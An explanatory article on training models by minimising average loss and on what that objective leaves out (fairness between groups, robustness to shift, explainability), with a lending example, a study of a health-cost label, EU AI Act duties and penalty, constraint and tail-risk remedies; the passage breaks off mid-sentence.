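# Expected loss minimisation in machine learning, and the fairness, robustness and explainability terms it omits

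## What does it mean to train a model by minimising expected loss?

Engineers train most machine-learning models on the principle of minimising expected loss. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. The expected loss, or *risk*, is the average loss over all the cases a model could meet, weighted by how likely each case is. Nobody knows these probabilities, so engineers can't compute the risk exactly. Instead, they choose the model with the smallest average loss on a set of past examples, a procedure called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). In *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, Holland and Tanabe (2023) find the principle in the field's standard textbooks, including both works on learning theory and applied introductions.

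The objective contains no term for fairness between groups of people, robustness to altered or unfamiliar inputs, or explainability (how far people can understand why a model gives its predictions). Some researchers add such terms, while others prefer to leave the objective unchanged and meet these requirements through the data, the finished model's decision thresholds, or safeguards outside training.

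### A lender's prediction problem

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and has records of past borrowers. Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, call the quantity of interest (repaid or not) the *label*, and the facts the bank knows beforehand, such as income and existing debts, the *features*. A model is a function h that takes the features x and returns a prediction h(x). The bank searches within a fixed *model class* rather than through every possible function. If the class is all weighted sums of the features with a cut-off for approval, training picks one member by setting the weights.

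To compare two members the bank needs a loss. Three are common:

- The 0/1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.
- The squared loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome.
- The logarithmic loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.

Suppose a model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying. If she repays, the squared loss is 0.01 and the logarithmic loss is about 0.11. If she defaults, they are 0.81 and 2.30. Had the model given her a 99% chance, the losses after a default would be 0.98 and 4.61. The logarithmic loss grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, while the squared loss of a probability never exceeds 1. Both losses treat a default by an approved borrower and the refusal of a good customer as equally bad. A bank that loses far more money on defaults can assign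 them a larger loss, but it has to make that choice before training starts.

With the loss settled, the risk of a model is

R(h) = E[loss(h(X), Y)],

where X and Y are the features and the label of an applicant whom chance sends to the bank, and E is the average over all such applicants. If one applicant in ten would default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody has a risk of 0.1 under the 0/1 loss. Under that loss the risk is simply the probability of a classification error, as Vapnik (1999), in *Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, points out. Put the squared loss in its place and the same formula describes regression, the prediction of a quantity such as the sum that a borrower will pay back.

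### Why past examples can stand in for future ones

The bank replaces the risk with the average over its n past borrowers, the *empirical risk*:

R̂(h) = (1/n) × [loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₙ), yₙ)].

The sample average is a reasonable estimate of the risk if the examples come independently from a single probability distribution and future applicants come from it too. For a model that the bank fixed before looking at the data, the sample average then converges to the risk as n grows, by the law of large numbers. With 10,000 borrowers and a true error rate of 10%, the observed rate will almost always lie between 9% and 11%.

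Training, however, uses the sample to select the model, so the model that scores best on it may do so partly by luck. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gives the condition under which ERM still works as the sample grows: the empirical risk must approach the true risk uniformly across all models in the class. Holland and Tanabe explain why this is enough. Let G be the largest gap between empirical and true risk for any model in the class. The trained model's true risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most G. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best model in the class, because training minimised it. The best model's empirical risk, in turn, exceeds its own true risk by at most G. The trained model's true risk is therefore within 2G of the lowest true risk in the class.

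How large G can be depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules on d features it is d + 1. If v is the VC dimension, then with probability at least 1 − η every model in the class satisfies

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(v(ln(2n/v) + 1) − ln η) / n].

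For a linear rule on ten features and 95% confidence, the square root is about 27 percentage points with 1,000 borrowers, 10 points with 10,000 and just over 1 point with a million. These figures are pessimistic because, as Vapnik notes, the worst rule in the class probably determines the bound. He derives a tighter bound for rules that make few errors.

The independence assumption is often false. Pfau and Jung consider it realistic, for many applications, only when the training data come from a sufficiently short period, and they advise engineers to keep measuring the error on fresh data. A recession, for example, pushes many borrowers into default together, so 10,000 loans from one bad year give a bank less information than 10,000 independent cases. The bank also has repayment records only for people it lent to, while the model must judge everyone who applies. The inequality above is not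 guaranteed to hold in either situation.

### Overfitting and the complexity penalty

A flexible enough model class contains a function that memorises every past borrower's outcome and guesses at random for anyone else. This function has zero empirical risk but is useless for predicting new borrowers' outcomes. It is an example of *overfitting*, in which a model fits accidents of the sample that do not recur in new cases. Engineers detect overfitting by setting some examples aside as a validation set and comparing the error on them with the error on the training data.

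Vapnik's remedy is *structural risk minimisation*. The engineer arranges model classes one inside the other, from rigid to flexible, and finds the model with the lowest training error in each. She then keeps the model for which the training error plus the square-root term is smallest. Moving to a more flexible class lowers the training error and raises the square-root term, so the best choice usually lies somewhere in between. One way to order the classes is by the size of the model's weights w, and in that case the whole procedure reduces to minimising

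R̂(h) + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ a fixed number. This is a *penalty term*, a quantity that stands beside the loss so that training trades it off against accuracy. Engineers call this one weight decay. Pfau and Jung describe such a penalty as equivalent to shrinking the model class, and also to enlarging the training set with slightly perturbed copies of its examples. The same change to a model can thus enter through the loss, the class or the data.

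In an early experiment, reported in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues trained classifiers on 600 small images of handwritten digits and tested them on 600 others. A linear classifier misread 12.7% of the test images with a negligible penalty and 6.3% with the best value of λ, though it then made some extra errors on the training set. The penalty mostly shrinks combinations of weights that hardly affect the training error. Blurring the images as well reduced the linear classifier's test error to 4.3%. A classifier that also used products of pairs of pixels reached 0.8%. It had 66,049 weights, but the team estimated its effective capacity under the penalty at only 196, and concluded that the theoretical bounds are far too pessimistic when capacity is calculated from the architecture alone. The test set was small, and the team acknowledged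 that a reliable estimate would in principle need a test set separate from the one used to choose λ, but these limitations are not enough to explain a halving of the error.

The gains were smaller when the starting point was stronger. Vapnik describes a neural network that read digits from the US Postal database, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. Plain ERM gave an error of 5.1%, and a training method that included a form of weight decay gave 4.1%, or about twenty fewer misread test digits. People misread about 2.5%.

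Adding a term to the loss is therefore not new. The complexity penalty differs from the terms later proposed for fairness or explainability in that its purpose is to lower the risk itself, so an engineer can try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest validation error. When a term serves another purpose, validation error cannot determine how large λ should be, and somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for that purpose.

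Engineers usually minimise the average loss by *gradient descent*, which starts from arbitrary weights and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the loss fastest. It moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this until the loss stops falling. With large training sets, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, whose average gradient estimates the full one. The method needs a loss that changes gradually with the weights. The 0/1 loss does not, because a tiny change in the weights either flips a prediction or has no effect. Guyon and colleagues therefore trained on squared error and counted mistakes afterwards. Training often minimises a substitute for the quantity that the model's makers care about, even when they are not considering fairness.

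### Where the average came from

Averaging over uncertain outcomes is much older than machine learning. Holland and Tanabe trace it to early eighteenth-century letters of the Bernoullis and Gabriel Cramer, and to a game that showed its limits. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 ducats if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The average payout is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the *utility* of the money, meaning what it is worth to the player, instead of the money itself. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality must choose as if maximising expected utility. Their theorem is a serious argument for averaging, but only if the numbers being averaged already reflect how bad each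 outcome is. A loss that an engineer picked because it suits gradient descent may not meet that condition.

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought expected loss into statistics. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds loss and risk functions already in Wald's article of 1939, though not always under those names. Holland and Tanabe add that Wald called the loss a "weight function", because some errors may matter more than others, and called its expected value the risk. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives an example close to the bank's problem, in which a buyer must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting only a sample. The better decision depends on the unknown share of defective units. The book also covers decision rules that minimise the largest risk over all the distributions that might be the true one, so the theory has included a worst-case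 alternative to a single average from early on.

Learning machines began with Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron in 1958. A 1962 proof showed that its training procedure reaches zero training errors whenever a linear rule can, but left open how well the machine would do on new data. Vapnik and Chervonenkis answered that question in a 1971 paper with a uniform version of the law of large numbers. The preface to Vapnik (1999), *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, dates their discovery to the 1960s, along with the work of Tikhonov, Ivanov and Phillips on regularisation, the family of methods that includes complexity penalties. Western computer scientists knew little of this work until the late 1980s. Leslie Valiant had not heard of Vapnik's work when he proposed a closely related standard for learning in 1984. According to Holland and Tanabe, David Haussler's 1992 model turned computer scientists'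 attention to the expected value of a general loss.

The average was chosen in large part for convenience. It splits into one contribution per example, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it and of its gradient. A median is easy to compute for one model but hard to minimise over many. Worst-case loss can fail to rank the options at all. For example, if the task is to estimate the mean of a normally distributed quantity under squared loss, every estimate has an infinite worst-case loss. Holland and Tanabe regard the average as a perfectly natural criterion, and in some cases exactly the right one, but see no reason in principle to consider only the average.

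Average loss is a good objective when errors are numerous and similar, and each does little harm. For a postal service sorting millions of letters, the total cost of errors is the average cost per letter times the number of letters, and it matters little which letters go astray. Much the same is true of a bank's loans if its loss function measures money. But each loan applicant gets one decision, and she can learn little from a low average about the errors that people like her can expect.

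### Next-word prediction has the same form

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, begins its training with the same objective. The features are the words so far in a text, and the label is the word that comes next (strictly a *token*, which may be a piece of a word). The text itself supplies the labels, so nobody has to write them by hand. The model class is a neural network with a fixed architecture, which returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the logarithmic one. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; if it gives it one in a hundred, the loss is 4.61. Over a text of n tokens the empirical risk is

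−(1/n) × [ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)],

where p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token after seeing the first.

Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood, which Vapnik lists among the classical methods that are cases of ERM. The model's probability for the whole text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and changing the sign and dividing by n gives the average loss. The model that makes the training text most probable is therefore the one with the lowest empirical risk.

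The independence assumption is more plausible for whole documents than for individual words, because neighbouring words depend heavily on each other. Even for documents, it fails where they copy one another. Developers then train the model in further stages with other objectives, starting from the weights that this minimisation produced.

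## What does a low average loss fail to guarantee?

Models with very different patterns of error can have the same risk, E[loss(h(X), Y)]. Holland and Tanabe list ways a model with the lowest possible average loss can still be highly unsatisfactory. It may do badly on a rare class or an under-represented group, fail when the data change, or expose people to a rare catastrophe. These failures come from different parts of the formula and need different remedies.

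### The average hides who bears the errors

Suppose that 90% of a bank's applicants belong to one group and 10% to another, and that the model class contains only two models:

| | Error rate in the larger group | Error rate in the smaller group | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Model 2 | 5% | 8% | 5.3% |

Among 10,000 applicants, model 1 makes 480 errors and model 2 makes 530, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM) selects model 1. However, 300 of model 1's errors fall on the 1,000 people in the smaller group. Model 2 would make 220 fewer errors in that group and 270 more in the larger group. Whether this is a good exchange is a moral and sometimes a legal question, but minimising the average loss decides it by weighting every error equally.

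The choice depends heavily on the relative sizes of the groups. If the smaller group made up 12% of applicants, the two models would have the same average loss, and above 12% ERM would pick model 2. ERM would also pick model 2 if the bank counted each error in the smaller group as 1.25 errors. A group's share of the data can therefore determine how accurate the chosen model is for that group, and that share may shrink further if errors drive people away.

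ERM sacrifices accuracy on a small group only when doing so lowers the average loss. If the class also contained a model with error rates of 2% and 8%, its average would be 2.6% and ERM would select it. Accuracy on one group conflicts with accuracy on the other when the model class is too rigid, or the features too uninformative, for one model to do well on both. Better features or a more flexible class may remove the conflict without changing the objective. ERM also tends to produce group calibration, in which a given score means the same probability of default in every group, but calibrated scores can still lead to very unequal error rates.

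Average loss can favour a useless model when one outcome is rare. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, imagine a cancer test that detects 99% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If 0.5% of the population has cancer, then among 100,000 people the test misses 5 cancers and raises 995 false alarms, or 1,000 errors in total. A rule that declares everybody healthy makes 500. The test becomes the better choice once a missed cancer counts for slightly more than two false alarms. An engineer can write that weight into the loss before training, or change the score at which the finished model raises an alarm. Either way, somebody has to judge how the benefit of finding a cancer compares with the harm of a false alarm.

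An average can account for disasters if the loss function assigns them the right values, but a sample often contains none. An accident that happens once in 100,000 cases is absent from about nine in ten samples of 10,000 cases, where it adds nothing to the empirical risk, however large its loss. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, cite the first known death in a self-driving car, which came after more than 130 million miles of testing. The car failed to brake for a truck that was unusually high, white against a bright sky, and badly placed across the road.

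A system in use handles a finite number of cases, so its actual error rate can be much higher than its expected error rate. For example, if a diagnostic model errs on 5% of patients on average and many clinics each use it on 20 patients, about one clinic in thirteen will see three or more errors, an error rate of at least 15%.

### The single distribution hides change

The guarantee behind ERM covers future cases from the distribution that produced the training examples. Kush Varshney, in an article on trustworthy machine learning for the magazine XRDS (2019), distinguishes four kinds of distribution shift, which a lender might meet as follows:

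- The features change (covariate shift). The bank opens branches in a region where applicants are younger.
- The frequency of the labels changes (prior probability shift). Defaults become more common overall.
- The relation between features and label changes (concept drift). After a rise in interest rates, people with the same income and debts default more often.
- The label's relation to something that influences both it and the features changes (confounding shift). Work at a local mine raises applicants' incomes and their chance of repaying, until the mine starts to lay people off.

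Testing on a validation set drawn from past records does not detect any of these problems, because the set comes from the same distribution as the training set.

Sometimes using a model causes the shift. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital's records, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If the hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have lost the treatment that had made them low-risk, and a closer fit to the records would have made the model more dangerous.

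People also change their behaviour in response to models that judge them. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve a credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This lowers their ratio of debt to available credit without changing their ability to repay. He also mentions that neural networks that did well on ordinary test images misclassified adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice.

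### The loss ignores most of what an error costs

The usual loss functions compare only a prediction h(x) with a label y. Varshney and Alemzadeh object that this measures discrepancy in the abstract, whereas the harm of a wrong decision depends on the person and the circumstances. Refusing a loan to a family with no other source of credit may do far more damage than refusing one to a family with savings. To reflect this difference, the loss would also have to depend on the features x.

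A loss function would also have to reflect somebody's point of view. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's account of lending, the applicant wants approval whatever her features indicate, the lender wants to approve only those likely to repay, and society wants a system that does not discriminate against protected groups. The usual loss matches the lender's view. They encountered the problem in a project on loans for solar panels in rural India, where application forms contained surnames, which strongly indicate religion and caste in that region. They considered using surnames in the model hazardous even if it improved accuracy, and comparing predictions with repayments could not have led them to that judgement.

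An expected loss could in principle include every such harm, but they are hard to quantify, especially for machines such as surgical robots, whose possible outcomes are too many to list.

### The label may stand for something else

If Y, a column in a data set, differs from what people care about, a model can have a low risk and still do the wrong job. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores, inputs and objective for primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.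 They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White.

The algorithm used a year's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred them to their doctors for consideration if it was above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure readings and blood test results than White patients with the same score. Researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients above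 the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because of the gap, any accurate prediction of cost had to understate Black patients' need for care.

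To isolate the effect of the label, the team trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the quantity they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
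| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first label to the last, even though the three look like reasonable substitutes by the usual measures of prediction. There was some reason to choose cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Choosing by illness also assumes that the sickest patients benefit most.

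The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Human review had achieved much less. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that such biases can be fixed without new fitting procedures, and their result is among the best evidence for correcting the data and leaving the objective alone.

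### Many models share the minimum

Even with the right label and an unchanging distribution, more than one model may achieve the lowest attainable loss. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Related work uses the name *Rashomon set* for all the models in a class whose loss is close to the lowest attainable. If these models behave differently under new conditions, ERM provides no basis for choosing the one that performs best there.

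The team distinguishes underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one example of such a conflict, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions help to predict cancer in medical photographs, so every model with the lowest loss will rely on them. Two models trained in the same way should then share this defect, whereas with underspecification their defects differ, and chance determines which ones a user gets.

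D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in training such as the starting weights. The models averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict how it would rank on the pixelated ones. A larger network, first trained on 300 million other images, was more accurate throughout, but over 30 runs its standard deviation was still 1.9 points on copies with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs. Its scores varied less on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, and its accuracy on ordinary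 photographs was a moderate guide to them.

The medical results are more tentative. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics agreed closely on images from familiar cameras, but less closely on images from a camera type absent from the training data. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test set, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a model for skin conditions also varied in their accuracy on particular skin types. For one of the four types tested, the variation was larger than chance would readily produce (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and the team treats the finding as exploratory.

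Underspecification makes further requirements seem easier to meet. In the two-model example, the bank must accept a higher average loss to help the smaller group. Where many models tie, it can choose among them by their error rates in each group or their performance on altered inputs, with little or no increase in average loss. D'Amour and colleagues suggest this possibility. An engineer can pursue it by adding a term to the objective, or simply by training several models and testing each before choosing.

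### Nothing in the formula asks for reasons

A model's risk depends only on its predictions. A short rule and a network with a billion weights have the same loss if they make the same predictions, so empirical risk minimisation does not favour the one that people can understand. Whether this is a defect depends on why people want to understand the model.

Lipton finds that, throughout the literature, people ask for interpretability when the formal objective does not match the real consequences of using the model. An employer who automates hiring wants decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but can usually optimise only productivity directly. He argues that trust in a model may also depend on which cases it gets wrong. If trust meant only confidence in its accuracy, a sufficiently accurate model would need no explanation. A model that errs only where human experts err can replace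 them with no expected harm, while one with the same average loss that fails on cases people find easy needs supervision.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness* in the problem statement, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify uncertainty about a missile's position and reason with it. When a problem statement is incomplete, something relevant is missing from it, so no calculation within it can reveal the error. Designers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Their idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or they may overlook a kind of bias until it appears. They may also optimise a clinical system for a stand-in for the real goal, such as lower cholesterol, without considering whether patients will keep taking the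 medicine. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include scientific research, where the aim is knowledge rather than prediction, and conflicts between well-defined goals, where it is unclear beforehand how to trade one off against another.

The pneumonia model shows the strength of this argument. A doctor reading a simple version of it would question a rule that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma, while a test on held-out hospital records would confirm the rule. The argument is weaker where people can state a requirement precisely. If the bank wants similar error rates in two groups, it can measure them without knowing how the model works. An explanation also only makes a gap visible, and somebody must still recognise and correct it. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that researchers have little agreement on what interpretability is or how to measure it. Lipton doubts that the word names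 a single property. He notes that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

### Risk, uncertainty and safety

Varshney and Alemzadeh cover many of these omissions by defining safety as the reduction of both risk and *epistemic uncertainty* for outcomes severe enough to count as harm. They say a decision involves risk when its outcome is unknown but the probability distribution is known, so that one can calculate the expected loss. It involves epistemic uncertainty when the distribution is at least partly unknown, for lack of knowledge that people could in principle obtain. ERM deals with risk but, in their view, leaves out epistemic uncertainty.

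Predictions can remain uncertain even if the training examples come from the right distribution, because some regions of the feature space contain almost no examples. Varshney worked on a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign. If the records contain a single Australian who has gone 17 years without promotion, the prediction for her depends almost entirely on how the model class happens to fill gaps in the data, and an error in that prediction barely changes the average loss.

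Some decision theorists reject the distinction because they think a rational person can also assign probabilities to the possible distributions. In their view, the problem is relying on one estimated distribution, and averaging over all the possible ones would fix it. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge this view but keep the distinction. In practice, the disagreement is over whether anyone can assign credible probabilities to conditions that the data do not cover.

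Varshney and Alemzadeh adapt four strategies from safety engineering to machine learning. *Inherently safe design* removes a hazard, for example by filling an airship with a gas that does not burn. In machine learning, it means using only models people can interpret, or excluding features that do not cause the outcome. This may reduce accuracy on data that resemble the training set.

*Safety reserves* work like the extra strength in a bridge. Let θ be the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) the risk of model h under them, and R*(θ) the lowest risk attainable by someone who knew θ. The engineer chooses the model that minimises the largest value over θ of either the ratio R(h, θ)/R*(θ) or the difference R(h, θ) − R*(θ). These two criteria can favour different models. Suppose the lowest attainable error is 2% in a boom and 6% in a recession, and that model A has error rates of 3% and 12% respectively,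 while model B has 5% and 8%. The ratio criterion favours A, because its largest ratio is 2 and B's is 2.5, but the difference criterion favours B, because its largest difference is 3 points and A's is 6. The same approach can limit how much riskier a model may be for a protected group. In the earlier lending example, a rule that no group's error rate may exceed twice the other's would exclude model 1 and admit model 2.

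The other two strategies operate largely outside the training objective. *Safe fail* lets the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Engineers usually trigger this when a case is close to the boundary between two predictions, but Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the boundary means little where examples are scarce. They recommend always sending rare combinations of features to a person. A person can review a loan application, but a self-driving car has milliseconds to react, and its only fallback is to stop in a reasonable manner. *Procedural safeguards* include audits, warnings to inexperienced users and the publication of data for outsiders to examine.

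### When the average is enough

Varshney and Alemzadeh call for these measures only in Type A applications, where decisions can quickly and seriously harm people. Examples are medical robots, self-driving cars, loan approval and parole. In Type B applications, such as advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering, errors do little harm and data is plentiful, so they consider it right to concentrate on minimising risk. An advertiser can train on billions of examples, test variants on live traffic and measure the average over millions of clicks. That average is close to the quantity the advertiser cares about, so extra terms would add work and complexity for little benefit.

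Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations unnecessary when mistakes have no significant consequences, or when people have studied a problem thoroughly and tested it in practice, as with aircraft collision avoidance. High stakes alone therefore do not make an explanation necessary, because long experience can provide the confidence that a low average loss on a data set cannot.

The boundary of Type B is open to dispute. Varshney and Alemzadeh include a biased job advertisement because any harm to the person who sees it is delayed and hypothetical. But across millions of people, such advertisements could substantially affect who hears of well-paid jobs. A large data set reduces overfitting and fills some of the empty regions, but it does not fix every omission. The choice between the bank's two models would be the same with unlimited data, and the health-cost label remained a poor measure of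 need among 3.7 million patients.

### Which omissions are legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act makes several of these requirements binding for "high-risk" systems, which include models for assessing people's creditworthiness. The duties apply to providers, the organisations that develop such systems or put them on the market under their own name. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Providers must examine the data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which is relevant to labels such as health cost. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 15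 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, including measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

None of the three articles prescribes a training objective, so a provider may comply through terms added to the objective, better data or safeguards around the model. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

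## How can a further requirement be written into the training objective?

Engineers can add a requirement to training by changing the data, the model class or the loss. Pfau and Jung treat these three changes as essentially equivalent ways to prevent overfitting, because each lowers the ratio of the model's effective size to the number of examples.

If the bank wants errors in the smaller group to count 1.25 times as much, it can multiply their loss by 1.25, or enter each of that group's records five times and every other record four times. Both give the same objective. But methods of imposing a requirement are not always interchangeable. A model that never receives applicants' surnames cannot use them directly, whereas a penalty on using them only discourages their use. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, note that a required property is guaranteed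 if every model in the class is designed to have it, but they consider such designs impractical for large modern systems. According to *CG4AI* (2026), the most common approach is to add a penalty to the loss.

### Penalty terms

A penalised objective has the form

R̂(h) + λ × g(h),

where g(h) measures how far the model h departs from the requirement, and λ is a number that the engineer fixes before training. Suppose the bank wants similar error rates in its two groups and sets g to the gap between them. Model 1, with error rates of 2% and 30%, has a gap of 28 points. Model 2, with 5% and 8%, has a gap of 3. Their scores are

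- model 1: 0.048 + 0.28λ
- model 2: 0.053 + 0.03λ

The scores are equal at λ = 0.02. Training still selects model 1 below that value and selects model 2 above it. The value of λ sets how many extra errors a smaller gap can offset. At λ = 0.02, narrowing the gap by one point offsets two extra errors per 10,000 applicants. The scores are equal there because model 2 makes 50 more errors than model 1 and narrows the gap by 25 points.

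The error gap between two groups is calculated by counting errors, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, just as it cannot minimise the 0/1 loss. Engineers instead use a smooth substitute, such as the gap between the groups' average logarithmic losses. Closing this gap does not guarantee equal error rates, so they still have to count the trained model's errors in each group.

Engineers can calculate the critical value of λ when there are only two models, but they don't have a list of the available models and their gaps for a neural network. They usually try several values of λ and train a new model for each.

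### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

A constraint states the level that the model must reach:

minimise R̂(h) subject to g(h) ≤ ε.

If the bank sets ε at 10 points, the constraint excludes model 1, however low its average loss, and training selects model 2. Any limit from 3 points to just under 28 gives the same result. Below 3 points, no model in the class meets the limit, so the bank would need better features or a more flexible class.

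Plain gradient descent has no means of enforcing such a limit. Engineers therefore use a *Lagrange multiplier* μ, a weight on the constraint that changes during training and never falls below zero. Together with the loss it forms the *Lagrangian*,

R̂(h) + μ × (g(h) − ε).

Training alternates between two updates:

1. Keep μ fixed and move the model's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the Lagrangian.
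2. Keep the model fixed and replace μ by μ + η × (g(h) − ε), or by zero if the result is negative. The number η is a step size.

While the model violates the constraint, μ rises, and the next steps do more to close the gap. Once the gap is below the limit, μ falls, and the steps give more weight to the loss again. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which μ stays at its starting value.

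Suppose the bank starts at μ = 0 with η = 0.1, and in each round picks the model with the lower Lagrangian. It first picks model 1, which exceeds the permitted gap by 18 points, so μ rises to 0.018. It picks model 1 again, and μ rises to 0.036. This is above 0.02, so the bank switches to model 2. Model 2's gap is 7 points below the limit, so μ falls to 0.029, then to 0.022 and 0.015. As μ is now below 0.02, the bank switches back to model 1, and the updates never settle on either model.

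One response to such cycling is to keep the whole sequence of models and draw one at random for each decision. In the long run, model 1 is chosen in 28% of the bank's rounds and model 2 in 72%. Drawing the models with these probabilities gives a gap of exactly 10 points and an average error rate of 5.16%, which is better than model 2's 5.3%. But two identical applicants could then receive different answers, which a bank would find hard to defend.

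When models change gradually, as neural networks do, engineers can instead damp the updates by making the multiplier depend on both the current violation and the accumulated past ones. The *augmented Lagrangian* method, which adds a penalty on the squared violation, has an equivalent effect.

An engineer can also impose a constraint on every example instead of on an average, with a separate multiplier for each example. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) develops this approach. A large multiplier means that the constraint is hard to meet for that example.

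### Replacing the average

Penalties and constraints keep the average loss and add a requirement to it. An engineer can also replace the average with another summary of the losses, such as *conditional value-at-risk*. This measure from finance is the average of a chosen share of the largest losses, such as the worst 20%. To calculate it on a sample, as Holland and Tanabe explain, one sorts the n losses from largest to smallest and averages the first k. The result is the ordinary average when k = n and the largest loss when k = 1.

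Suppose that one borrower in ten defaults and that a model must give all ten the same chance of repaying. At 90%, which matches the records, the average logarithmic loss is 0.33 and the average of the two worst losses, which is the conditional value-at-risk here, is 1.20. At 80%, the figures are 0.36 and 0.92. The average loss is higher at 80%, but conditional value-at-risk is lower because the loss on the default is smaller. Conditional value-at-risk is lowest at 50%. Protecting against bad cases can therefore make a model's probabilities less accurate.

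If the bank applies conditional value-at-risk to individual applicants under the 0/1 loss, it still chooses model 1, because among the worst 10% of applicants model 1 errs on 48% and model 2 on 53%. If the bank instead sets each applicant's loss to her group's error rate, the worst 10% are the smaller group. Model 1 has an error rate of 30% in that group and model 2 has 8%, so the bank chooses model 2. It makes the same choice for any worst share up to about 83% of applicants. Holland and Tanabe note that researchers have used conditional value-at-risk in this way to pursue fairness between subgroups.

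*Tilted risk* avoids a sharp boundary between the losses that count and those that do not. It replaces the average with

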